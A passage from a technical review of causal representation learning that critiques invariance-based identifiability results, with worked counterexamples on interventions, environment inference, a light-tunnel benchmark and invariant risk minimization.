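which contains only the lamp. A candidate encoder must therefore have one output that accounts for the whole ratio, and raising any other output must leave the ratio unchanged. If the ratio always rises or always falls with the lamp's strength, the lamp itself must then stay unchanged too. The lamp therefore depends on a single output. Two Gaussians with the same variance and different means meet this condition.

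In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023), von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues use this argument to recover any number of variables, each up to a reversible rescaling. The researcher must know which datasets form a pair, but need not know which variable each pair targets. Individual photographs are not matched across datasets. Varici and colleagues prove that even the pairing can be unknown if the researcher also has a dataset without interventions.

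Yao and colleagues count these results as cases of invariance, with the intervention's target as what stays the same. This stretches their definition, because the lamp is supposed to be the invariant block but is the only variable whose mechanism differs between the two collections. The collections instead share a fact about the experiment, namely which variable the experimenter changed. The proof also relies on both interventions being perfect, since with imperfect ones the ratio would usually depend on shape as well.

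For two variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues need only one perfect intervention on each, plus a dataset without interventions. If the researcher assigns the right target to each dataset, the proof has two steps. First, the dataset with new shapes differs from the ordinary one only in the factor for shape, so the log-ratio depends on shape alone, and shape must depend on one output alone. Second, in the dataset with a random lamp, the lamp has the same distribution at every shape, and under the model, the second output must too. The percentile-matching argument used earlier for a single variant latent then shows that this output depends on the lamp alone.

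If the researcher swaps the two targets, an incorrect model might still fit. To rule this out, von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that the ratio p̃(z2)/p(z2 | z1) has different distributions in the ordinary data and in the data with new shapes. This assumption should fail only for specially matched distributions. They also simulated 50 systems of two variables and fitted models with different graphs and targets. Only models with the correct graph and targets approximately recovered the variables, and in most cases these models also had the highest likelihood on held-out data.

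### Is one imperfect intervention on each variable enough?

Corollary D.1 of Yao and colleagues goes much further. It allows any smooth, reversible mixing and requires only one imperfect intervention on each variable, plus an ordinary dataset. The researcher must know the causal order and which dataset changed which variable. The corollary states that every variable is then recoverable up to a reversible rescaling. The proof starts with the last variable and works backwards:

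1. Compare the ordinary dataset with the one where the camera changed. Shape and lamp come before exposure, so their joint distribution is the same in both. By Theorem 3.1, two outputs with the same joint distribution in both datasets block-identify shape and lamp.
2. Compare the ordinary dataset with the two where shape and lamp changed. The score in the direction of exposure is the same in all three. By Theorem 3.1, an output with an unchanged score identifies exposure.
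3. Drop exposure, treat the first two outputs as new observations from a shorter chain, and repeat with the lamp as the last variable.

The first step infers a block from a single pair of environments. It assumes non-triviality, which the curved blend in the previous section violated. In fact, a single pair of environments always violates it. Let F(z3 | z1, z2) be the probability, given shape and lamp, that exposure is at most z3 in the ordinary dataset. Let F̃ be the same probability with the new camera, and define

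D = F(z3 | z1, z2) − F̃(z3 | z1, z2).

For any given shape and lamp, D has the same distribution in both datasets. For any positive level t, the exposures at which D exceeds t form one or more intervals, and D equals t at both ends of each. The probability of an interval from a to b differs between the datasets by D(b) − D(a), which is zero. Negative levels work the same way. An encoder can therefore add a small multiple of D to its shape output. If D changes smoothly and at a bounded rate with shape, the encoder stays invertible. The joint distribution of its first two outputs is still the same in both datasets, even though the first now depends partly on exposure.

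The second step fails for another reason. The slope along one output depends on which other outputs are held fixed, so whether the score changes depends on those outputs too. Suppose the encoder returns (z1, z2, z3 + z2). Raising the third output with the first two fixed raises only exposure. The log-ratios r1 and r2 contain only shape and lamp, so they stay unchanged, and the third output passes the test even though it mixes exposure with the lamp.

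If raising the third output never changes r1 or r2, and these ratios are sensitive to shape and lamp almost everywhere, then shape and lamp must stay the same too, so they depend only on the first two outputs. The second step therefore proves what the first was meant to prove, but exposure remains unidentified.

No better proof can rescue the corollary as stated, because it has a simple counterexample. Let z1 = u1 and z2 = z1 + u2, with independent standard Gaussian noises. One intervention raises the variance of u1 to 4, and another raises the variance of u2 to 4. Now replace the lamp with

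w = z2 − z1/2 = z1/2 + u2,

and adjust the mixing function to compensate. Shape still causes w, the causal order is the same, and each intervention still changes the same noise. Both models produce identical photographs in all three datasets. But w is not a function of the lamp alone, so these data cannot identify the lamp. A perfect intervention would distinguish the two models. If the lamp were set at random, z2 would be independent of shape and w would not.

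Earlier researchers had already pointed to this limit. Von Kügelgen and colleagues warned that imperfect interventions that replace only the noise aren't enough to distinguish the causal variables from the noises behind them, and noted that the last step of their two-variable proof fails without perfect interventions. Varici and colleagues cite a proof that, even with linear mixing, imperfect interventions generally leave each variable mixed with its causes. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect interventions are too weak to identify the full graph, but not that they are also too weak to identify the variables.

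The corollary also doesn't settle the conjecture of von Kügelgen and colleagues, although Yao and colleagues say it does. The conjecture concerns one perfect intervention per variable, with unknown targets. The main difficulty is ruling out every wrong assignment of targets to datasets, which the corollary avoids by assuming that the researcher knows the targets.

A weaker result still holds if the score test is applied to every dataset in the chain, requiring that a change to one variable leave the scores of all later outputs unchanged. Shape then depends only on the first output, and the lamp only on the first two. Each variable can be recovered up to mixing with earlier ones, for any smooth mixing function, provided the interventions make enough difference and the researcher knows the order.

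### The "nintervention" experiment

Yao and colleagues also tested their claim with a change that makes no causal sense, which they call a "nintervention". It gives one variable a new distribution and cuts all its arrows, both incoming and outgoing. Variables that used to depend on it continue to respond to its old value. For the lamp, the new density is

p(z1) p̃(z2) p(z3 | z2 old).

The photograph shows the new lamp, but the camera sets its exposure based on the old one. A real intervention on the lamp would change the exposure, whereas here the joint distribution of shape and exposure stays the same and the new lamp is independent of both. In the workshop version, Yao and colleagues called these conditions "controversial (non-causal)".

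The simulation used a chain of three Gaussian variables:

| Variable | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | Ordinary | 10.5 | 0.8 |
| z2, given z1 | Ordinary | 0.02 z1 | 0.5 |
| z3, given z2 | Ordinary | z2 + 3 | 1 |
| z2 | After the nintervention | Drawn once per run from 2 to 5 | 0.02 |

An invertible neural network with three layers mixed the variables. An autoencoder then trained on 200,000 samples for 500 epochs, with the loss

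reconstruction error in both datasets + MMD between the datasets for outputs 1 and 3.

(The printed formula compares reconstructions of the changed data with the ordinary data, presumably a misprint.) A flexible regression then predicted each true variable from outputs 1 and 3. Averaged over three choices of the new mean, R² was 0.863 for z1, 0.872 for z3 and 0.065 for z2.

The autoencoder therefore kept most of the two invariant variables and little of the changed one, with no genuine intervention on the chain. But the causal part of the claim didn't need an experiment, because the loss depends only on the two datasets, not on how they were produced. A genuine intervention could have produced exactly the same datasets under a different graph, so the nintervention is nonsensical only if the chain is the true graph. For example, if shape caused exposure and both caused the lamp, a perfect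 intervention on the lamp would leave shape and exposure unchanged and make the lamp independent of both.

The R² values add evidence that training can find roughly the right code in an easy case. There are only three variables, and the first link, between z1 and z2, is so weak (a correlation of about 0.03) that cutting it changes almost nothing. The lamp's mean moves by at least 3.5 of its old standard deviations, while its spread shrinks from 0.5 to 0.02. Fewer than 2 in 10,000 ordinary samples have a lamp value above 2, so it is easy to tell which dataset almost any sample came from.

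Yao and colleagues state that their new distributions satisfy non-triviality, but calculating the function D for the lamp given shape and exposure shows that they don't. A blend of shape and lamp could have reached the same minimum loss. Something about the networks or the training that the theorem doesn't account for seems to have favoured a better solution. Yao and colleagues also report no run without the MMD term, which would show how much the invariance contributed.

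The experiment doesn't extend to score-based methods. A real intervention on the lamp changes exposure's distribution but preserves its score, while the nintervention preserves the distribution but changes the score. In the ordinary data, the score in the direction of z3 is −(z3 − z2 − 3). After the nintervention, it is about −(z3 − 3.2)/1.25, which no longer depends on the lamp, z2. A method that assumed the chain and required this score to stay the same would impose a false constraint. For these methods, the causal graph determines which scores should match, so not every change that preserves marginal distributions can replace an intervention.

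### Actions over time and overlapping tasks

In videos, the invariance is that the untouched variables follow the same rule from one frame to the next. CITRIS, a method by Phillip Lippe and colleagues, learns from videos in which the researcher knows which variables each action targets. Yao and colleagues describe its encoder as one that should be able to predict the untouched variables from the previous frame without knowing about the action. If one action changes only the lamp and another only the shape, exposure is the overlap between the two untouched blocks.

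This reasoning fails if variables affect one another within a frame. If the camera responds to the lamp immediately, for example, an action on the lamp changes exposure in the same frame, although nobody touched the camera. CITRIS assumes there are no such effects. A later version allows them only if actions sometimes cut the immediate influence. Another successor, BISCUIT, doesn't require known targets but still needs a recorded variable that carries information about the actions.

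Supervised learning can avoid interventions. Suppose each photograph has two labels, one a weighted sum of shape and lamp and the other a weighted sum of lamp and exposure. With the correct code, predicting each label takes two outputs, so a linear predictor has four nonzero weights. If the code instead returns z1 + z2, z1 − z2 and z3, predicting the first label still takes two outputs but predicting the second takes all three, so the predictor has five nonzero weights. Yao and colleagues describe methods by Lachapelle and colleagues and by Fumero and colleagues that use this difference by rewarding predictors with few nonzero weights.

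These two labels isolate only the lamp, which both use. The code (z1 + z2, z2, z3) also needs just four weights, so the shape output may still contain the lamp. A third label that depended on shape alone would rule out this blend, because predicting that label would take one output with the correct code and two with the blended one.

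## What has to be known in advance, and what happens when it is wrong?

In all these examples, the researcher knew something about the photographs before training began. They knew that two pictures showed the same object, that one studio had changed its lamp, or that two labels depended on the same variable. The theorem assumes that the researcher has this knowledge.

Yao and colleagues require the researcher to specify which data pockets share a property, what kind of property it is (equal values, equal distributions and so on), and how many latent variables it covers. The researcher doesn't have to specify what those variables mean, the mixing function or the causal graph.

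For interventions, though, meeting the third requirement can involve knowing part of the causal graph. When a new photographer changes the lamp, the invariant block contains only shape if exposure follows the light, but if someone sets the exposure by hand, it contains both shape and exposure. A researcher who knows the size of the block therefore knows something about what the lamp affects.

### What the data can check

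| Assumption | Can data show that it is false? | Can data show that it is true? |
|---|---|---|
| Matched views share some value | Yes | Yes, but not which variable it is |
| Two collections share the distribution of some variable | Only if no other variable or blend passes | No |
| The block has a given size | Often for matched views, less often for collections | No |
| The invariance is non-trivial | No | No |
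| The mixing function is invertible | No | No |

The assumption that the views are correctly matched is the easiest to check. If someone shuffled the pairs, so that each photograph had a random partner, the squared difference between the two codes in a pair would average 2 for any code with variance 1. No encoder could lower this average, so the researcher would notice the problem. If a code that varies across photographs agrees within pairs not used in training, the two views must share something.

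Invertibility is harder to check because the data contain no information about what the mixing function discards. For example, an object twice as large and twice as far away looks almost the same in a photograph. An autoencoder could reconstruct every photograph perfectly from the ratio of size to distance, and one could not tell from its reconstruction error that the ratio depends on two variables.

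For unmatched collections, passing the test with a few environments proves little. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) shows this for measured features, where invariance means that the relation between the features and a label stays the same. In its example, two environments leave two candidates, one feature alone or both together, and a third environment rules out the pair. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for a similar problem: the differences between environments expose every direction in which the unstable features can vary. If those features don't vary between environments at all, more samples can't help.

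### Choosing the size of the block

Suppose matched photographs share only the object's shape, but the researcher asks the encoder for two shared outputs. If the outputs agree exactly across matched photographs, both depend only on shape, so the codes lie on a curve and can't spread evenly over a square. The loss therefore can't reach its minimum, but a very flexible encoder can come close. It can lay the shapes out along a path that winds back and forth across the square, and use the lamp's strength only to fill the narrow gaps between the turns. So in practice, the researcher has to decide how small a loss counts as success.

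A researcher who asks for too few outputs gets no such warning. If the views share a box's height and width and the researcher asks for one output, the encoder can return the area. The area is the same in both views of every pair and doesn't depend on the lamp, but it doesn't determine the height or width.

This is why Ahuja and colleagues search downwards from the largest possible block. They can guarantee that a solution exists at the correct size, but they can't rule out one at a larger size, so the straight blend of shape and lamp could end the search too early.

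Another approach uses a penalty to choose the number of variables. In the previous section's example, one label is a sum of shape and lamp, and the other is a sum of lamp and exposure. An encoder with four outputs could return the lamp twice, once for each label. A penalty on nonzero weights wouldn't remove the copy, because each label would still need only two nonzero weights. According to Yao and colleagues, the method by Lachapelle and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that the number of latent variables is known, while Fumero and colleagues drop that assumption and add a penalty that rewards sharing variables across labels.

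The sharing penalty is an entropy of the weights. If all the nonzero weights are equal, an encoder with one lamp output puts a quarter of the total weight on shape, half on the lamp and a quarter on exposure, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. With two lamp outputs, each of the four outputs gets a quarter of the weight, and the entropy is 2 bits. The penalty is therefore lower for the encoder without the duplicate lamp output. The researcher no longer has to know the number of variables, but has to choose the strength of each penalty.

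### Interventions with unknown targets

Sometimes a researcher has several datasets from interventions but doesn't know which variable each one changed. If the mixing is linear, the researcher can recover the causal order of the variables from the data. For example, in the chain from shape to lamp to exposure, with one perfect intervention on each variable, the researcher would compare each intervention dataset with the ordinary one.

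The log-ratio for the intervention on shape contains only shape, so its slopes, measured in the pixels, always lie along a single direction. The log-ratio for the lamp contains shape and lamp, so its slopes usually span two directions. The slopes for exposure span the directions of lamp and exposure. The dataset with only one direction must be the one where shape changed. Once the researcher removes that direction, the lamp dataset has one left and the exposure dataset still has two, so the lamp comes next.

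Yao and colleagues describe an extension by Varici and colleagues to interventions that change several variables at once. Suppose the first dataset changes shape and lamp, the second lamp and exposure, and the third shape and exposure. If each variable changes in the same way every time, the log-ratios add up:

(first + third − second) / 2 = the log-ratio for shape alone.

The researcher doesn't know these weights, so the algorithm searches for combinations of datasets that add only one new direction. The targets must vary enough across datasets for such combinations to exist. If the lamp and the camera only ever changed together, no combination could separate them.

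With nonlinear mixing, one variable's slopes can point in different directions for different photographs, so counting directions no longer works. Yao and colleagues conjecture that the restrictions many earlier papers place on the mixing function or the causal model serve partly to reveal the order. Their corollary for unrestricted mixing requires the researcher to supply that order.

### Can an algorithm find the environments?

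A large dataset may combine several environments without recording which sample came from which. An algorithm could try to separate them, but how it divides the data can determine which variable looks invariant. In the single collection described earlier, shape and lamp are independent standard Gaussians. If the algorithm separates bright photographs from dark ones, shape has the same distribution in both halves. If it separates tall objects from flat ones, the lamp does. If it splits by the sign of z1 + z2, the distribution of z1 − z2, a blend of the two, stays the same. The photographs alone give no reason to prefer one of these splits.

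Existing methods therefore need another signal, usually labels and a classifier's mistakes. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) first train an ordinary classifier. They then split the examples into two environments so that the relation between the classifier's output and the true label differs as much as possible from one environment to the other. Finally, they train a new model to rely on features whose relation to the label is the same in both.

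Creager and colleagues test their algorithm on pictures of landbirds and waterbirds, most of them against their usual backgrounds. The first classifier tends to rely on the background, so the algorithm puts most of the birds on unusual backgrounds into one environment. This raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 18% relative to ordinary training. They prove that splitting the pictures by whether label and background agree gives the strongest contrast if the first classifier relies only on the background. Their proof doesn't cover a classifier that also uses the bird.

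Cross-risk minimization (XRM) makes the first classifier rely more heavily on the easy feature. In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) train two networks, each on a random half of the data. Each network also predicts the labels of the half it hasn't seen. When it makes a confident mistake there, the algorithm may replace the true label with the mistaken one, which the other network then learns. With two classes, a mistake made with 90% confidence has an 80% chance of replacing the label. Replacing labels this way makes both networks depend on whatever feature is easiest to learn. Examples that either network gets wrong form one environment, and the rest form the other.

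On four standard benchmarks, the average accuracy for the worst-performing group was 67.3% without environment labels, 80.4% with XRM's labels and 80.6% with human labels. Tuning XRM required no annotated environments.

These results depend on the easy feature being the unstable one. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that input-label pairs alone can't establish this. Their example uses coloured handwritten digits and two environments of equal size. In one version, the digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while its colour matches 80% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. In the other version, the colour matches 85% of the time in both environments, while the shape matches 80% of the time in the first and 70% in the second.

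Once someone pools the environments, the two versions are identical. In both, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85%, and the two features err independently. But the stable feature is shape in the first version and colour in the second. Lin and colleagues tested several methods after reversing most of the unstable feature's relation to the label:

| Method | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
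|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Environments inferred by the method of Creager and colleagues | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant learning with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Pezeshki and colleagues found the same weakness in XRM, which scored 71% when shape was stable and 57% when colour was. They acknowledge that no one could choose the right method from the pooled training data.

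Lin and colleagues restore a guarantee by adding side information, such as the time or place of each observation. They require the environments to depend only on this information. First, the side information must reveal nothing more about the label once the stable features are known. Second, for every unstable feature, there must be some way to divide the data using the side information so that the feature's relation to the label differs between the groups. Under some further assumptions, these conditions are enough to choose the right features from a list of measured ones. Lin and colleagues also prove that each condition is necessary.

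Creager and colleagues' method violates the first condition because it uses the labels to assign examples to environments. An algorithm that puts all the positive examples in one environment and all the negative ones in the other can make even a stable feature look unstable.

In practice, results depend on the quality of the side information. One test involved detecting smiles in photographs of faces, using a dataset in which smiling was linked to gender. With one extra attribute, such as whether the person looked young, worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, the same as with ordinary training. With seven attributes, it rose to 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for invariant learning that used gender to define the environments.

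Later work hasn't removed the need for such information. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) offers guarantees about prediction error, but these don't assume that a stable relation exists, so they don't ensure that the environments it finds will reveal one. The proof by Lin and colleagues covers choosing measured features and some linear cases, but not general nonlinear encoders. The result described earlier for linear mixtures of Gaussian variables shows that the latent variables can be recovered without environment labels, but only under those restrictions. Yao and colleagues leave environment discovery to future research.

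### Two mistakes in the studio

Suppose the photographer changes the lamp between the two pictures of each object, but the researcher believes it stayed the same. The researcher trains an autoencoder with two outputs and penalises any difference between the pictures' codes. The first output returns shape, which causes no trouble. The second returns cz2, where c is the scale at which the encoder records the lamp.

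If the two lamp settings are independent with variance 1, the average penalty is 2λc², where λ is its weight. Suppose also that training adds noise of variance s² to the code, as variational autoencoders do. The smallest possible average error in reconstructing the lamp with a linear decoder is then s²/(c² + s²), so the encoder has to minimise

s²/(c² + s²) + 2λc².

If λ is at least 1/(2s²), the minimum is at c = 0, so the encoder discards the lamp and the decoder draws every object under average lighting. With a smaller λ, the lamp remains in the code at a reduced scale. Without noise, the encoder can make c tiny and the decoder can enlarge it again, so both losses approach zero and the mistake is almost undetectable.

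In unmatched collections, the same false belief can have a different effect. Suppose the distribution of shape stays the same across environments and the distribution of lighting changes, but the researcher believes the reverse and asks for one invariant output. If the environments are varied enough, the encoder recovers shape fully and its loss is zero, but the researcher labels the output as lighting. Anyone who changed this output to predict the effect of a new lamp would be changing the object's shape instead.

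The opposite mistake is to miss an invariance. Suppose the photographer changes only the camera's exposure between the two pictures, so shape and lamp both stay the same. The researcher knows that the shape is shared but not that the lamp is, and asks for one shared output. Shape passes the test, but so do the lamp and the blend (z1 + z2)/√2. If shape and lamp are independent with variance 1, the blend predicts only half the variance of shape. Asking for two shared outputs would have identified shape and lamp as a block, and a second set of pairs with different lamps could then have separated them.

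Missing an invariance does less damage if it concerns a part of the representation that the researcher never used. In the earlier example with three collections, a researcher who overlooks the shared distribution of lamp strengths can still recover shape if the invariance of shape is non-trivial. Lamp strength is then treated as a variant latent, so nothing constrains its output.

### A physical system with known variables

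Even correct prior knowledge may not be enough for training to succeed. To test this, researchers need real data with known values of the latent variables. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, built such a test with a light tunnel. A lamp with red, green and blue LEDs shines through two rotating polarisers towards a camera. Sensors along the tunnel measure light, electrical current and the polarisers' angles.

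The five latent variables are the two angles and the brightness of the three colours. A computer sets them, so their true values are known. The causal relations among them are artificial, because the computer draws the settings from a model that Gamella and colleagues chose. The test therefore involves a real mixing function but does not show whether real causes behave as the theory assumes.

The optics are simple. Pixel values depend almost linearly on the three colours until the camera overexposes, and the polarisers dim the light by a factor proportional to cos²(θ1 − θ2) plus a small constant. So the centre of the image mainly shows the difference between the two angles, but reflections near the edge reveal each angle separately. A network trained with the true values could reliably recover all five variables from new images.

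Gamella and colleagues tested three methods, following each one's assumptions about the latent variables. For comparison, they also ran each method on a noiseless simulator. The table shows two of the methods. The first, a contrastive method by Buchholz and colleagues, received 10,000 images from each of six environments. The second is CITRIS, the method for videos with known actions.

| Method and measure | Ideal value | Real data | Simulator |
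|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: mean correlation with the true variables | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive: errors in the causal graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average R² for the matching variable | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: highest R² for a wrong variable | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method worked fairly well on the simulator and failed on the real images, which suggests that it can't handle the noise in real measurements. CITRIS failed on both, so noise can't be the main reason for its failure. Gamella and colleagues left out the step of CITRIS's original procedure that uses the true variables to select the best model, because a researcher wouldn't normally have them.

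The third method, the 2023 multi-view method of Yao and colleagues, relies most directly on invariance. Gamella and colleagues gave it 60,000 observations, divided into four views: the images, a set of current and light readings, and one sensor for each angle. They also specified which outputs each pair of views shared, so they supplied all the prior knowledge that the theorem requires.

The method recovered the three colours from the images and the light readings, even though different colour settings can give similar readings, which violates an assumption of the theory. It failed to recover either angle from the images and the matching angle sensor, although each sensor reading is almost a copy of the true angle. The sensors' encoders learned the angles well, but the image encoder did not. Results on the simulator were similar. Gamella and colleagues suspect that the angles are hard to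 find in the images without supervision, but they can't rule out the choice of network or the limited amount of data as the cause.

Gamella and colleagues published corrections after discussions with Francesco Locatello, a co-author of the invariance paper, and his colleagues. The corrections clarified that different settings of the tunnel do produce different images, and fixed a statement about the R² measure. The main finding that no method consistently recovered the variables did not change.

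*CausalVerse* (2025) is a larger benchmark of realistic simulated images and videos whose causal variables are known. It covers more complex scenes than the tunnel, but simulation can't reproduce every irregularity of a physical sensor. Three later studies have reused the tunnel for other purposes. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the same dataset to predict one light sensor from the colour settings while hiding both polarisers. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) and *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) use tunnel data to test whether invariance helps a predictor under new conditions. All three score predictions of measured quantities, which a model can get right without recovering the latent variables.

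## Does a predictor that works in every environment recover the latent variables?

Yao and colleagues treat domain generalization methods as special cases of their theorem. If they are right, a prediction rule that keeps working in new environments also recovers the latent variables behind the label.

### When the causes are measured

The simplest case has no mixing function, because the researcher measures the possible causes directly. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, developed a method for this case. The researcher has a target Y, such as the activity of one gene, and features X1, …, Xp, such as the activities of other genes, all measured in several environments. A set S of features passes the test if

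Y^e = r(X_S^e, ε^e), with the noise ε^e independent of X_S^e,

where neither the function r nor the distribution of the noise changes with the environment e. In other words, the distribution of Y given the features in S is the same everywhere.

The full set of direct causes of Y passes if no environment intervenes on Y itself and no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes. Changing a cause alters how often each of its values occurs, but not how Y responds to it. The researcher doesn't need to know which variables each environment changed.

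Other sets may also pass, so the method keeps only the features that all passing sets share. It reports X1 as a cause if {X1} and {X1, X2} are the only sets that pass, but it reports nothing if {X1} and {X2} both pass. With real data, the true set of causes passes the statistical tests with high probability. Whenever it does, every feature the method reports is a true cause.

Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in the knockout data than in the ordinary data, so the empty set of features failed. Once they accounted for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer statistically significant, so the set containing only that gene passed.

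### When the features have to be learned

A single pixel is rarely a cause of anything, so testing sets of pixels would be pointless. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore learn the features with an encoder g. An encoder passes their test if one predictor w is the best possible predictor from its output in every environment:

w minimises R_e(w ∘ g) for every environment e,

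where w ∘ g means applying the encoder and then the predictor, and the risk R_e is the average prediction error in environment e. For squared error, this means that the average of Y given the code is the same in every environment. Among the pairs of encoder and predictor that pass, invariant risk minimization (IRM) chooses the one with the lowest total risk.

Their main example has three variables:

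X1 = noise with variance σ²

Y = X1 + noise with variance σ²

X2 = Y + noise with variance 1

X1 is a cause of Y, and X2 is an effect. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The table gives the coefficients of the best linear predictor of Y.

| Features used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on X1 stays the same across environments. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the pooled data, would put most of the weight on X2. If someone later set X2 to a million, the predictions would be badly wrong.

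The method of Peters and colleagues finds no cause here, because the noise in Y has a different variance in each environment. Requiring the code to have the same distribution everywhere, as in the comparison of unmatched datasets, would rule out X1, whose variance doubles. IRM accepts X1 because it compares only the average of Y given the code across environments.

Finding the best predictor for every candidate encoder is expensive, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a shortcut. The encoder itself outputs the prediction, and a penalty applies if multiplying that prediction by a number w slightly different from 1 would reduce the risk:

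Σ_e [ R_e(g) + λ (∂R_e(w·g)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

In the example, let the encoder return aX1 + bX2. The penalty is zero in an environment exactly when

σ²(a + 2b − a² − 2ab − 2b²) = b².

This holds at both values of σ² only if both sides are zero, so b = 0 and a is 0 or 1. An encoder with a = 0 predicts nothing and has a high risk, which leaves a = 1, the correct answer. Two environments are enough here only because the encoder is linear. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out that the main guarantee for IRM requires a linear encoder, a linear predictor and diverse environments.

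### Why invariant risk minimization can fail

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model in which the label y is 1 or −1. Some latent variables have the same relation to the label in every environment, and others have a relation that varies. The paper assumes unlimited data in each environment, so the failures it reports don't come from small samples.

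*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that, for linear mixing, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than variant latents. Otherwise it relies on the variant latents. To see why, suppose the environments are photo studios and the label y is whether an object is a vase or a bowl, which are equally common. The object's shape, z1, has mean y in every studio. Each studio also has two lamps, with settings z2 and z3, which photographers adjust to suit the object. Given y, the three latents are independent and each has variance 1.

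| Studio | Mean of z2 | Mean of z3 | Mean of z2 + z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2y | y | 3y |
| Second | y | 2y | 3y |
| New | −y | −2y | −3y |

The sum of the lamps has the same relation to the label in both training studios, so it passes the IRM test. Guessing the label from the sign of the sum gives an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 16% for the sign of shape, so IRM's objective favors the lamps. In the new studio, where the photographers' habits are reversed, the rule based on the sum is wrong 98% of the time. A third training studio in which both lamps had mean y would have ruled the sum out.

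Images probably have far more variant latents than anyone has environments, so the requirement is hard to meet in practice. Nonlinear encoders cause a further problem, because they can behave differently in different regions, and with many variant latents the data from each environment concentrate in a small region. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that is nearly identical to the correct one on the training data and nearly optimal under the IRM penalty. In a sufficiently different environment, it makes the same predictions as an ordinarily trained model on almost every example. If the variant latents' relation to the label is reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero.

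The same results hold for several proposed replacements, including the penalty on differences in risk that Yao and colleagues later used. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also examines how the practical penalty differs from the original IRM condition.

### One prediction, many encoders

These failures concern prediction. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, asked whether even a perfect invariant predictor would reveal the latent variables. In their model, the latent variables z produce both the photograph, x = f(z), and the label:

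y = r(z) + noise.

Each environment sets some or all of the latent variables to fixed values but never intervenes on the label. The researcher looks for an encoder g and a predictor w that minimize squared error in the worst environment.

If the environments include every way of fixing all the latent variables at once, the combined function w ∘ g is unique. For every possible photograph x, it must return r(f⁻¹(x)), the average label for the latent variables behind x. If a predictor returns anything else for some photograph, it does worse in the environment that fixes the latent variables at the values behind that photograph. Every picture in that environment is the same photograph, so the predictor's error is the variance of the noise plus the square of its difference from the correct value. The correct function's error never exceeds the variance of the noise in any environment, so its worst-case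 error is lower.

But the encoder itself is not unique. For any invertible map ψ,

w ∘ g = (w ∘ ψ⁻¹) ∘ (ψ ∘ g).

The new encoder applies ψ to the code, and the new predictor undoes ψ before predicting. The predictions don't change, so the error in each environment doesn't either, and no amount of data could distinguish the two encoders. Arjovsky and colleagues had already noticed this and used it to justify fixing the predictor in their penalty. It wasn't a problem for them because they wanted only the predictions.

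One might hope to remove the freedom by requiring r and w to be linear. Suppose the label is the sum of shape and lamp plus noise, and the encoder returns

(z1 + z2, z2³ + z2).

A linear predictor can return just the encoder's first output. The second output then has no effect on the prediction, so it can be any function that keeps the encoder invertible. Bing and colleagues prove that the same happens for any linear rule with two or more latent variables, because linearity constrains the code in only one direction.

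More labels would add more constraints. If a second label were z1 − z2 plus noise, and both predictors were linear, the two-number code would have to be a linear function of shape and lamp. The sparse predictors described earlier could then help separate shape from lamp, but Bing and colleagues point out that this approach uses neither invariance nor interventions.

In the journal version, Bing, Hochsprung and colleagues (2024) give the same two impossibility theorems and extend the uniqueness result to a collection of environments that covers every possible subset of the latent variables being fixed. This is a small step, because the collection includes the environments that fix all of them. They also question whether recovering each latent variable separately is the right goal, since a weaker form of recovery may be enough if people want causal representations mainly for robust prediction.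 For example, one method they cite can predict the effects of new interventions from a code that is correct only up to an affine map.

Even the uniqueness result requires infinitely many environments, which is unrealistic. With a finite number, the predictor has to extrapolate to values absent from its training data. Bing and colleagues note that this is impossible for nonlinear functions without strong assumptions about their form.

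### Is equal risk a case of the theorem?

Bing and colleagues conclude that invariance alone does not identify latent variables, while Yao and colleagues seem to prove that it does. The results are compatible because the two papers impose different requirements. Yao and colleagues require the code itself to have the shared property, and they assume through the non-triviality condition that no function of an outside variable has it. Bing and colleagues require only that the prediction be right, and many different codes can produce the same prediction.

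A predictor can still sometimes identify a latent variable. If the label depends only on shape and the label's average always rises with shape, the unique predictor is an increasing function of shape, so it block-identifies shape. But if the label depends on the sum of shape and lamp, the predictor recovers only that sum.

This matters for domain generalization, where Yao and colleagues treat equal risk as the invariance. They assume that the label in environment k is

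y^k = w\* z_A^k + ε^k,

where z_A is the invariant block, w\* is the same in every environment and ε^k is noise. They infer that the true weights w\* have the same risk everywhere. But that risk is the variance of ε^k, and their assumptions only require this variance to be bounded, not equal across environments.

In the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, the variance does change. The correct predictor, X1, has a risk of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. For any predictor aX1 + bX2, the risk is

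σ²[(a + b − 1)² + (b − 1)²] + b².

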